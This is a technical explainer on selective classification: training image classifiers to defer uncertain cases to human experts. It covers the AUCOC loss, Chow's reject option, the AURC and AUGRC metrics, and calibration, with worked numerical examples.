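# Training models to defer to people: the AUCOC loss and selective classification

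## Sorting cases between a model and a human reviewer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are used alongside people. Online platforms, for example, use a program to remove posts that plainly break the rules and leave the doubtful ones to human moderators. Selective classification is the study of classifiers that can withhold a prediction. *Expert load matters* (Sangalli, Erdil and Konukoglu, 2023) proposed a method of training neural networks for this, the AUCOC loss, named after the "area under the confidence operating characteristic curve". It aims to train a network that makes few mistakes on the cases it keeps and sends few cases to people.

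A classifier might label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. For each photograph, it outputs two class probabilities that add up to 1. One image might get 0.97 for benign and 0.03 for malignant, and another 0.42 and 0.58. The model predicts the label with the higher probability, and that probability usually serves as its confidence, which is 0.97 for the first image and 0.58 for the second. The clinic picks a confidence threshold, also called the operating point, such as 0.80. It accepts the model's label for every image with confidence at or above the threshold, and a dermatologist examines the rest.

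Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 images through the program, which gets 120 of them wrong. At the threshold of 0.80, 200 images go to the dermatologist. The deferral rate is then 20%, and the coverage, the share of cases the program handles without deferring, is 80%. If 40 of the 800 remaining labels are wrong, the selective risk is 5% and the selective accuracy is 95%, compared with an accuracy of 88% without deferral. Raising the threshold to 0.90 might double the dermatologist's workload to 400 images and leave 12 errors among the other 600, which would lower the selective risk to 2%. Plotting selective accuracy against deferral rate for every possible threshold gives the confidence operating characteristic (COC) curve.

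Real systems show the same trade-off. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain-tumour MRI scans, used entropy instead of confidence. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The study's two networks classified 96.2 to 96.4% of all scans correctly. With the least certain 5% set aside for a radiologist, they classified about 98.0% of the rest correctly. Per 1,000 scans, this reduces the networks' errors from about 37 to 19. The networks were therefore wrong on about 18 of the 50 deferred scans, or more than one in three, compared with about one in 27 of all scans.

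A model may also defer cases that it has labelled correctly. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes a system that refers a lesion to a dermatologist unless the prediction's confidence is high enough and its entropy low enough. In published examples, the system correctly labelled a common mole at confidence 0.988 and a melanoma at 0.941. It also labelled a third lesion correctly, at 0.553, but flagged it as uncertain. Referring a lesion like this takes up the dermatologist's time without preventing an error.

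### Three versions of the problem

Researchers have set up this problem in three ways, which differ in how much they assume about the person who receives the deferred cases.

Selective classification assumes nothing about that person. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair $(f,g)$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ is a selection function, equal to 1 where the classifier answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the average of $g$, and selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases:

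$$R(f,g)=\frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The definition covers only the answers the model gives, not what happens to a rejected image, which might go to a doctor, to a second camera, or to nobody. A designer can cap the risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) fixes the coverage, as does much recent work.

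In the delegation setting of the AUCOC paper, an expert reviews every case the model abstains on, which takes time. Sangalli and colleagues are mainly concerned with medicine, where complex images need specialists and low-income countries have few of them. They trained a network in the ordinary way on DermaMNIST, a public collection of small skin-lesion images, and it classified 71.6% of images correctly. To reach 90% accuracy on the images the network kept, a clinic would have to hand 43.5% of the images to experts. To reach 95%, it would have to hand over 56.2%. The thresholding rule is the same as in selective classification, and Wu and colleagues call the two definitions similar. They say the main difference is that the AUCOC paper has a more global goal, good performance across all deferral rates at once, while selective classification usually aims at one target coverage. Neither version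 has a term for the expert's mistakes.

Learning to defer brings those mistakes into the training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier $h$ together with a rejector $r$, which is 1 when the case goes to the expert. They want to minimise the loss of the whole system:

$$L(h,r)=E\big[\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\ell_{\exp}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

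The first term penalizes the classifier's errors on the cases the system keeps, and the second is the loss from the expert's answer $m$ on the cases it defers. If every error adds 1 to the loss, whoever makes it, the best policy defers an image exactly when the true probability of the most likely class is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on that image. This policy keeps a label with a 58% chance of being right if the dermatologist is right about such lesions only half the time, but defers a case whose label has a 95% chance if the dermatologist is right 99% of the time. A single confidence threshold can't make both decisions, because any threshold that keeps the 58% label also keeps the 95% one.

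Training a model this way requires examples of the expert's own decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the approach, reported higher accuracy at each deferral rate than a model trained to reject cases without considering the decision-maker's strengths. If the penalty for deferring to the expert is instead a constant $c$ for every case, the loss of Mozannar and Sontag reduces to the older problem of the reject option, in which the model should answer only when its confidence is at least $1-c$.

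### The reject option, from characters to neural networks

That older problem comes from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognising characters blurred by bad printing or noisy equipment as a problem in statistical decision theory. One version was to weigh the consequences of each decision in advance and minimise the expected loss. Another was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is the same as the fixed-coverage problem.

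The usual reference for the cost-based rule is a further paper by Chow, from 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule as follows. The designer sets a penalty for rejecting a case, and the classifier abstains whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the classifier should answer when $1-p$ is below 0.2, or equivalently when $p$ is above 0.80. Setting the lesion clinic's threshold at 0.80 therefore means treating one needless referral as a fifth as bad as one wrong label.

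Often nobody can say how large the penalty for abstaining should be, because a missed melanoma and ten minutes of a dermatologist's time are not measured in the same units. Two alternatives are to cap the risk or to fix the coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of optimal strategy, which is to predict the label with the lowest expected loss and abstain when that loss is above a cut-off. Only the position of the cut-off differs, apart from some randomisation among cases that fall exactly on it. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known.

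Banks have used this approach on a large scale. *Industrial bank check processing* (Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin, 2001) describes a commercial cheque reader used at more than 100 large sites in five countries. It processed over 10 million documents a day and read 65 to 85% of them, with a misread rate of about 1%, the same as a human operator's. At 10 million a day, that left 1.5 to 3.5 million documents for people to key in. Sangalli and colleagues cite this system as a precedent for their curve.

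The theory developed more slowly. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. They concentrated on noise-free problems, where some classifier in the candidate set is perfect. If the set is finite, a learner can avoid errors by answering only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of rejected cases shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This limit on rejections does not hold in general for infinite sets. Even with linear classifiers, a learner that must never err has to reject every case for some data distributions.

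Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks that were already trained. They ranked the predictions by the largest output of the softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. This method, called softmax response, is a strong baseline that any special training has to beat. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an accuracy of 93.5%. With a threshold chosen to keep the error below 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet, softmax response had an error of 10% when the network classified 60% of the images. A more elaborate score, based on repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, had an error of more than 20% at the same coverage.

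Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that the classifier and the rejection rule would need to be trained together for the best performance. They presented working with a fixed network as a first step. The AUCOC loss, introduced in *Expert load matters* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, goes further in that direction by adding a term to the ordinary training loss that rewards a larger area under the COC curve.

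### Why ordinary training may fall short

If a network's class probabilities were exact, the optimal strategy would be Chow's rule, a single threshold on confidence, and no special training could improve on it. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Every trained network has such errors. They matter for deferral only if they change the order of the cases, because the order alone decides which images reach the dermatologist first.

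Ordinary training does not look at that order directly. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. Each example contributes by itself, and no part of the loss compares the confidence of a right answer with the confidence of a wrong one. Consider two hypothetical models that label the same four lesions as benign or malignant:

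| Lesion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, confidence 0.70 | right, confidence 0.95 |
| 2 | right, confidence 0.70 | right, confidence 0.95 |
| 3 | right, confidence 0.70 | right, confidence 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong, confidence 0.65 | wrong, confidence 0.65 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Both models have an accuracy of 75%, but Model B has the lower cross-entropy, the measure used in training, because it is very confident in two of its right answers. If the dermatologist reviews the lesion Model A is least confident about, lesion 4, the three remaining labels are all correct. Model B is least confident about lesion 3, so deferring that case leaves its mistake in place. Model A is therefore better for a clinic that can defer one case in four.

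The example shows that the two goals can conflict, but not how often they do. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the true probabilities give the lowest cross-entropy, and the conflict disappears. For finite models, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a ranking error in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* At a given coverage, it is the average chance of being right on the best possible selection of cases, minus the average chance on the cases selected by confidence score. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, they tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by one constant after training. This improved calibration, meaning that stated confidence matched the actual frequency of being right more closely. It left the shortfall in selective accuracy largely unchanged, because rescaling hardly reorders the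 cases. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most. A method that changes the labels of uncertain examples during training helped slightly.

These results favour methods that change the ranking. The AUCOC loss is designed to do this, but it was not one of the four methods compared. Ranking is also only part of the problem, because Rabanser and Papernot found that noisy labels and models with too little capacity can cause large gaps by themselves.

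Confident mistakes are the hardest to handle, because the model's confidence in them is above any threshold a clinic would want to use. Sangalli and colleagues note that modern deep networks tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) tested five uncertainty estimation methods and a baseline on skin lesions. Overall, uncertainty ranked the errors well enough to support selective referral. But on the hardest images, which most of the methods got wrong, entropy fell and overconfidence peaked, and moving the threshold does not fix that. The same images also tended to be difficult for the different methods, which suggests that some of these errors come from the images themselves and would persist with another method. The patients were mostly light-skinned, so the favourable result on referral cannot be extended to darker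 skin without new data.

Selective classifiers do worse on data unlike their training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested them on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. Selective accuracy fell further below the ideal, and abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. The brain-tumour study had no unusual or degraded scans to test on, so it presents its 95% coverage as a candidate setting for radiologists to validate.

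## Measuring how accuracy rises as more cases are deferred

To draw a COC curve, the tester needs a set of test cases with known labels, the model's confidence in each prediction, and whether each prediction was right. Sangalli and colleagues sort the cases by confidence and use each confidence in turn as the threshold. They plot the deferral rate at each threshold on the horizontal axis and the selective accuracy on the vertical axis.

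Consider a new pair of hypothetical models, A and B, that sort skin lesions into several classes. Each labels five images, with confidences of 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, and each gets three of the five right. From the most to the least confident, Model A's labels are right, right, right, wrong, wrong. Model B's are right, wrong, right, right, wrong. Raising the threshold past one image at a time gives five points on each curve:

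| Images deferred | Deferral rate | Selective accuracy of A | Selective accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Model A's curve rises to 100% and stays there. Model B's curve falls in the middle because it labelled the second and third images it defers correctly, while its mistake at confidence 0.70 remains among the cases it keeps. A clinic that could defer only one image in five would get the same accuracy from either model.

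The area under the curve, AUCOC, summarises all the deferral rates in one number:

$$\mathrm{AUCOC}=\int_0^1 E[c\mid r\ge r_0]\,d\tau_0$$

Here $r$ is the confidence, $r_0$ is the threshold, $\tau_0$ is the deferral rate at that threshold, and $c$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. With a finite test set, the simplest estimate is the average of the selective accuracies at all thresholds. This is (0.60 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.870 for Model A and 0.703 for Model B. Sangalli and colleagues list the deferral rates for $N$ cases as $1/N$ up to 1. However, their definition counts only cases strictly below the threshold, so the rates run from 0 to $(N-1)/N$, as in the table. Selective accuracy is undefined at a deferral rate of 1 because the model keeps no cases.

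Researchers in selective classification more often plot selective risk against coverage. Selective risk is 1 minus selective accuracy, and coverage is 1 minus the deferral rate, so this is the same curve flipped vertically and horizontally. The area under it, AURC, is 1 minus AUCOC when every error counts as 1, which gives 0.130 for Model A and 0.297 for Model B. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. On average, Model A would then be wrong on 13% of the cases it keeps, and Model B on 30%.

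*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on 10,000 images. The network's error rate was about 29% with no deferral and about 6% when it kept only the half of the images it was most confident about.

### How much each error adds to the area

AURC is also a weighted count of errors, with more weight on errors the model makes with higher confidence. If the most confident label is wrong, the error counts at every cut-off, first as the only label kept, then as one of two, and so on. In the five-image example, it adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.283 to the sum of the selective risks. An error on the least confident image counts only when the model keeps all five, so it adds 1/5.

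Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, write the weight in terms of harmonic numbers, $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, with $H_0=0$. If $r$ is now a case's rank, counted upwards from the least confident, then

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}\left(H_N-H_{N-r}\right)\ell_r$$

where $\ell_r$ is 1 if the label at that rank is wrong and 0 if it is right. For five images, the weights from the most to the least confident are 2.283, 1.283, 0.783, 0.450 and 0.200. Model A's errors are on the last two images, which gives (0.450 + 0.200)/5 = 0.130. Model B's are on the second and the fifth, which gives (1.283 + 0.200)/5 = 0.297. Both results match the areas found from the curve.

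The weights always average 1, and setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary error rate. AURC is therefore the error rate with some weight moved from doubtful cases to confident ones. If confidence is unrelated to being right, AURC equals the error rate on average.

As the test set grows, the weight approaches $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases whose confidence is no higher than that of the case being weighted. An error at the middle of the ranking has a weight of about 0.69, one with 99% of cases below it has a weight of 4.6, and one with 99.9% below it has a weight of 6.9. The weight has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues also use these weights in a training loss.

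### Separating ranking from the error rate

A classifier can have a low AURC because it makes few errors or because it ranks its errors below its correct predictions in confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that a classifier with a 5% error rate and a random confidence ranking can have an AURC of 0.05, and so can a much less accurate classifier with a perfect ranking. In a large sample, the second classifier would have an error rate of about 30%.

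Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC to make such comparisons fairer. It is the model's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. The lowest value occurs when every wrong label ranks below every right one. Selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches $1-e$, where $e$ is the error rate, and rises only as the model starts to keep its errors. For a large test set, the area under this ideal curve is approximately

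$$\mathrm{AURC}^{*}\approx e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

On the CIFAR-100 network, the exact sum gave 0.04802 and the formula gave 0.04800. The formula is much less accurate for five images. With $e=0.4$, it gives 0.094, while the exact lowest value is 0.130. Model A's AURC equals this exact value, so its excess AURC is zero. Model B's excess AURC is 0.167.

Excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy. A random ranking has an excess AURC of about $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$, which is 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.250 at 30%. Two equally useless confidence scores can therefore have very different excess AURCs if their classifiers differ in accuracy. Cattelan and Silva divide the excess by its value for a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. On this scale Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.62.

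Even so, excess AURC is informative when the network and the data stay the same. Geifman and colleagues used it to follow a CIFAR-100 network through training. On the 5,000 held-out images with the highest confidence, the ranking improved at first and then got worse, and the finished network was among the worst at ranking them. On the 5,000 images with the lowest confidence, the ranking improved until the end. They report the same pattern on every dataset they considered. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can worsen the ranking of the cases a clinic would leave to the model, even while it improves the ranking of the rest.

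### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. They accept selective risk, the chance that an accepted label is wrong, as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. At low coverage the model keeps very few cases, so a single mistake produces a high selective risk, and the average gives that risk the same weight as the risk at high coverage.

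Suppose two models each label five images. One is wrong on its first and fifth most confident images, and the other on its second and fourth. Both have an accuracy of 60% and an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one) of 50%. But the first model's AURC is 0.497 and the second's is 0.347. In an example with 20 predictions, Traub and colleagues showed that AURC can even improve when accuracy and AUROC both get worse.

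They propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all cases that the model both keeps and gets wrong. Deferred cases stay in the denominator. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is called AUGRC, and lower is better. If $E_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ most confident cases, the two areas differ in one place:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{E_k}{k},\qquad \mathrm{AUGRC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{E_k}{N}$$

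For Model A, the generalised risks are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 as the number of kept images grows from one to five, so AUGRC is 0.12. For Model B, they are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so AUGRC is 0.20. The two rankings in the previous example have the same AUGRC, 0.24. Under AUGRC, an error's weight falls in equal steps from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In a large sample, an error at the very top counts twice as much as one in the middle, compared with about 14 times as much under AURC with 10,000 cases.

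AUGRC has a simple relation to accuracy and AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is accuracy. This is half the chance that two randomly drawn cases are either both errors, or one error and one right answer with the error ranked higher. Improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC.

For the five-image models, however, the formula gives 0.08 and 0.16 instead of 0.12 and 0.20, because the two calculations treat the curve between points differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which agrees with the formula. Averaging the values at the cut-offs adds $1/(2N^2)$ for each error, or 0.04 for two errors among five images. The addition is the same for models with equal accuracy. If their accuracies differ, it can change which one has the lower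 AUGRC, so comparing them requires the same convention for both.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. The rankings under each measure were stable enough across 500 random resamples of each test set that chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the change.

CIFAR-10 is the clearest case. Traub and colleagues compared the score from Deep Gamblers, a training method that learns when to abstain, with an entropy score averaged over runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and ranked its errors better by AUROC, but its AURC was worse. Much of the difference in AURC came from a few of its 446 errors, which had very high confidence. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Under AUGRC, Deep Gamblers moved from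 eighth place to third and the entropy score from fifth to seventh. Their AUGRC values were close, at 4.40 and 4.73 undetected errors per 1,000 images, averaged over thresholds.

The criticism of AURC is convincing for benchmarks with noisy labels, where a mislabelled test image can look like a confident mistake. It is weaker for a clinic that plans to defer most of its cases, because a confident mistake makes up a large part of the errors among the few labels the clinic accepts. AUGRC gives little weight to such low coverage, since generalised risk can never exceed coverage. AURC and AUGRC can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross, because a model that makes no more errors than another at every coverage cannot have a higher AURC or AUGRC. Since AUCOC is 1 minus AURC, the criticism also applies to what the AUCOC loss is designed to improve.

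Reporting both areas is one solution. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does so for a system that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. But AUGRC does not always provide evidence independent of AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, compared two confidence scores taken from the same predictor. Accuracy was therefore identical, and AUGRC necessarily ranked the scores in the same order as AUROC. In one comparison, the score with the better area over the whole curve was 8.2 percentage points worse at the chosen operating point, although there were too few data to establish whether that difference was real.

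Comparing how well models rank cases by confidence also takes more labelled data than comparing their accuracy. If two models give an image the same label, its true label cannot affect which model is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because one model may have been more confident in the shared mistake. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that the true labels of the cases where the models disagreed were always enough to identify the more accurate model, but never enough to identify the one with the lower AUGRC. Even when the cases to label were chosen optimally in hindsight, identifying the model with the lower AUGRC took 56 to 57% of the labels on average.

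### Ranking is different from calibration

All these areas depend on the order of the confidences and ignore their numerical values. Calibration is about the values: among cases with confidence 0.70, a calibrated model is right 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

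Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$. Sangalli and colleagues made a toy example with two models, each with three correct predictions out of five. The models have the same accuracy and the same ECE with five bins, but different AUCOCs. If the confidences are 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the models also have the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, a calibration measure that doesn't use bins.

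ECE can miss the difference because it does not depend on the order of cases within a bin. A bin with confidences of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 and one wrong prediction has an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 67%, whichever prediction is wrong. But if these are the three most confident of five cases, moving the mistake from 0.65 to 0.75 lowers AUCOC by 0.30. Narrower bins do not solve the problem, because a similar pair of models exists for any number of bins, as Sangalli and colleagues note.

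A model with a lower ECE can even be the worse one for deferral. With bins 0.2 wide, Model B is almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02. Its three labels between 0.60 and 0.80 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 67%, and its two labels between 0.40 and 0.60 have an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 50%. Model A has an accuracy of 100% in the upper bin and 0% in the lower one, which gives an ECE of 0.38, but it is better for deferral because its ranking is perfect. This example is only an illustration, since five images are far too few to estimate calibration in practice.

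Calibration is still useful to a clinic that wants to read a confidence of 0.80 as an 80% chance of being right. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, reports AURC and ECE separately for this reason.

### When rescaling confidence changes the curve

Many calibration methods apply a function to a trained network's confidences. If the function is strictly increasing, it keeps the cases in the same order, so the COC curve doesn't change. If every confidence is squared, for example, a threshold of 0.36 sends the dermatologist the same images that a threshold of 0.60 did before. Such a function could make Model A well calibrated, but it would not improve Model B's COC curve, because the mistake at 0.70 would still rank above two right answers.

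A function with flat steps can make the curve worse because it creates ties. Histogram binning is a calibration method that replaces all the confidences in a bin with one value. With the bins above, it would leave Model B's top three images tied with each other, and its bottom two as well. Model B's AUCOC would then fall from 0.703 to 0.645 if ties are handled as in *ShiftGuard*, by averaging over all orders within a tied group. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective classification because it destroys the order within each bin.

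Temperature scaling is harder to classify. It divides a network's raw scores, or logits, by a constant $T$. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure, which raises each class probability to the power $1/T$ and then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

With two classes, the order of the cases does not change either. Confidence then depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two logits, through the formula $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, and a larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature. With three or more classes, confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes:

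$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

In this formula, $q_j$ is the probability of class $j$ divided by that of the top class, and the sum runs over every class except the top one. Raising the temperature increases small ratios by a larger factor than ratios near 1.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. One image has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so a system would defer the second image before the first. At $T=3$ their confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. The first image has two moderately likely alternatives, and both gain from the higher temperature. The second has one alternative that is already almost level with the top class at $T=1$, so it has little left to gain.

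*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows the same effect with three images and four classes:

| Temperature | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 |

Each of the three temperatures gives a different confidence order. Image 2 moves most because its remaining probability is split evenly among three classes, at 0.20 each.

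Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare because two given images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is incomplete, since a change from $T=1$ to $T=3$ can cross many of these temperatures. Their CIFAR-100 experiment is better evidence, because temperature scaling left excess AURC largely unchanged for all three network designs. They also cite earlier studies that found small improvements in ranking.

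Combining results from several models can change the order of cases even when each model's own order stays the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is the test set for a model trained on the rest. Each fold had its own temperature, so putting all the predictions into one list mixes confidences on five different scales. The AURC of that list can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs. The study therefore draws its statistical conclusions from the separate values and uses the combined curve only as an illustration.

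## Turning the area under the curve into a training loss

Training a neural network means changing its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of labelled images, computes a loss, and works out the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. AUCOC depends only on which of the model's labels are right and on the order of its confidences. A very small change in the weights normally alters neither, so the gradient of AUCOC is normally zero and can't guide training.

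Model B from the five-image example shows the problem. Its AUCOC is 0.703, and it makes a mistake at confidence 0.70, above correct labels at 0.65 and 0.55. Lowering the mistake's confidence to 0.66 leaves the area at 0.703. Lowering it to 0.64 puts it below one of the correct labels, and the area jumps to 0.803. The gradient is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at it. Correctness has the same problem, because a label stays wrong until the true class overtakes the predicted one.

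### A smooth estimate of the area

Sangalli and colleagues get around this by spreading each case over a small range of confidences. They use kernel density estimation, which places a narrow bell curve, the kernel, on every confidence in the batch and averages the curves. For a batch of $N$ cases with confidences $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the estimated density of cases at confidence $r$ is

$$p(r)\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}K(r-r_n),\qquad K(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\alpha}\,e^{-u^2/2\alpha^2}$$

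The bandwidth $\alpha$ sets the width of the curves. If it is too small, the estimate is almost as jagged as the original, and if it is too large, right and wrong labels blur together. Sangalli and colleagues choose it by Scott's rule of thumb, which in its usual form for kernel estimates is $\alpha=sN^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the confidences and $N$ is the number of samples. If $s$ is 0.2, the bandwidth is about 0.06 for a batch of 512 and 0.10 for a batch of 32.

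The same curves give an estimate of correctness. Each case contributes its kernel multiplied by $c_n$, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by the density gives the average correctness of the cases near confidence $r$:

$$m(r)=\frac{\sum_n c_n K(r-r_n)}{\sum_n K(r-r_n)}$$

For Model B's five images, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.087, and $m(0.70)$ is 0.65. The mistake at exactly 0.70 has the largest single weight, but the correct labels at 0.65 and 0.75 together outweigh it.

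The COC curve needs two totals at each threshold $r_0$: the share of cases below it, which is the deferral rate $\tau_0$, and the share of cases that are both above it and right, written $S$ here. Both are areas under bell curves, so the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$ gives them directly:

$$\tau_0=\frac1N\sum_n\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{r_0-r_n}{\alpha}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-r_n}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

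$$S(r_0)=\frac1N\sum_n c_n\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1-r_n}{\alpha}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{r_0-r_n}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

The estimated selective accuracy is $a=S/(1-\tau_0)$. Sangalli and colleagues use the sorted confidences of the batch as thresholds, which gives a series of points $(\tau_k,a_k)$, and add up the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

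$$\mathrm{AUCOC}\approx\sum_k\frac{a_{k-1}+a_k}{2}\,(\tau_k-\tau_{k-1})$$

The AUCOC loss is $-\log(\mathrm{AUCOC})$. It is 0 for an area of 1 and grows without limit as the area approaches 0. An area of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and an area of 0.7 gives 0.357.

### Which confidences the loss raises and lowers

The area adds up selective accuracy over a fixed range of deferral rates. The gradient therefore has to measure how selective accuracy changes when the network changes slightly but the clinic keeps deferring the same share of images. When confidences change, the threshold has to move with them to keep that share constant. Sangalli and colleagues enforce this by setting the derivative of $\tau_0$ to zero.

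Suppose the confidence $r_n$ of a single case rises slightly. With the threshold held still, a little of that case's kernel would cross from the deferred side to the accepted side, and the deferral rate would fall. To keep the rate constant, the threshold must rise by

$$\frac{dr_0}{dr_n}=\frac{K(r_0-r_n)-K(r_n)}{N\,p(r_0)}$$

The total $S$ then changes for two reasons. If the case is right, more of its kernel now lies above the threshold, although some may spill past 1 at the other end. This adds $\frac{c_n}{N}[K(r_0-r_n)-K(1-r_n)]$. Meanwhile, the higher threshold pushes other cases out of the accepted group. Their average correctness is $m(r_0)$, so this removes $m(r_0)\,p(r_0)$ times the threshold's movement. Combining the two and adding up over all deferral rates gives

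$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{AUCOC}}{dr_n}=\frac1N\int_0^1\Big[(c_n-m(r_0))K(r_0-r_n)-c_nK(1-r_n)+m(r_0)K(r_n)\Big]\frac{d\tau_0}{1-\tau_0}$$

Only the first term, which compares a case with its neighbours, matters for confidences well inside the range from 0 to 1. Near confidence 0.70 in Model B, where the average correctness is 0.65, the mistake gets a push of −0.65 and a right label gets +0.35, each multiplied by the kernel. Gradient descent on the loss therefore lowers the mistake's confidence and raises the confidence of the right labels around it. Where the neighbouring labels are all right or all wrong, the first term is zero, because reordering them would not change the curve.

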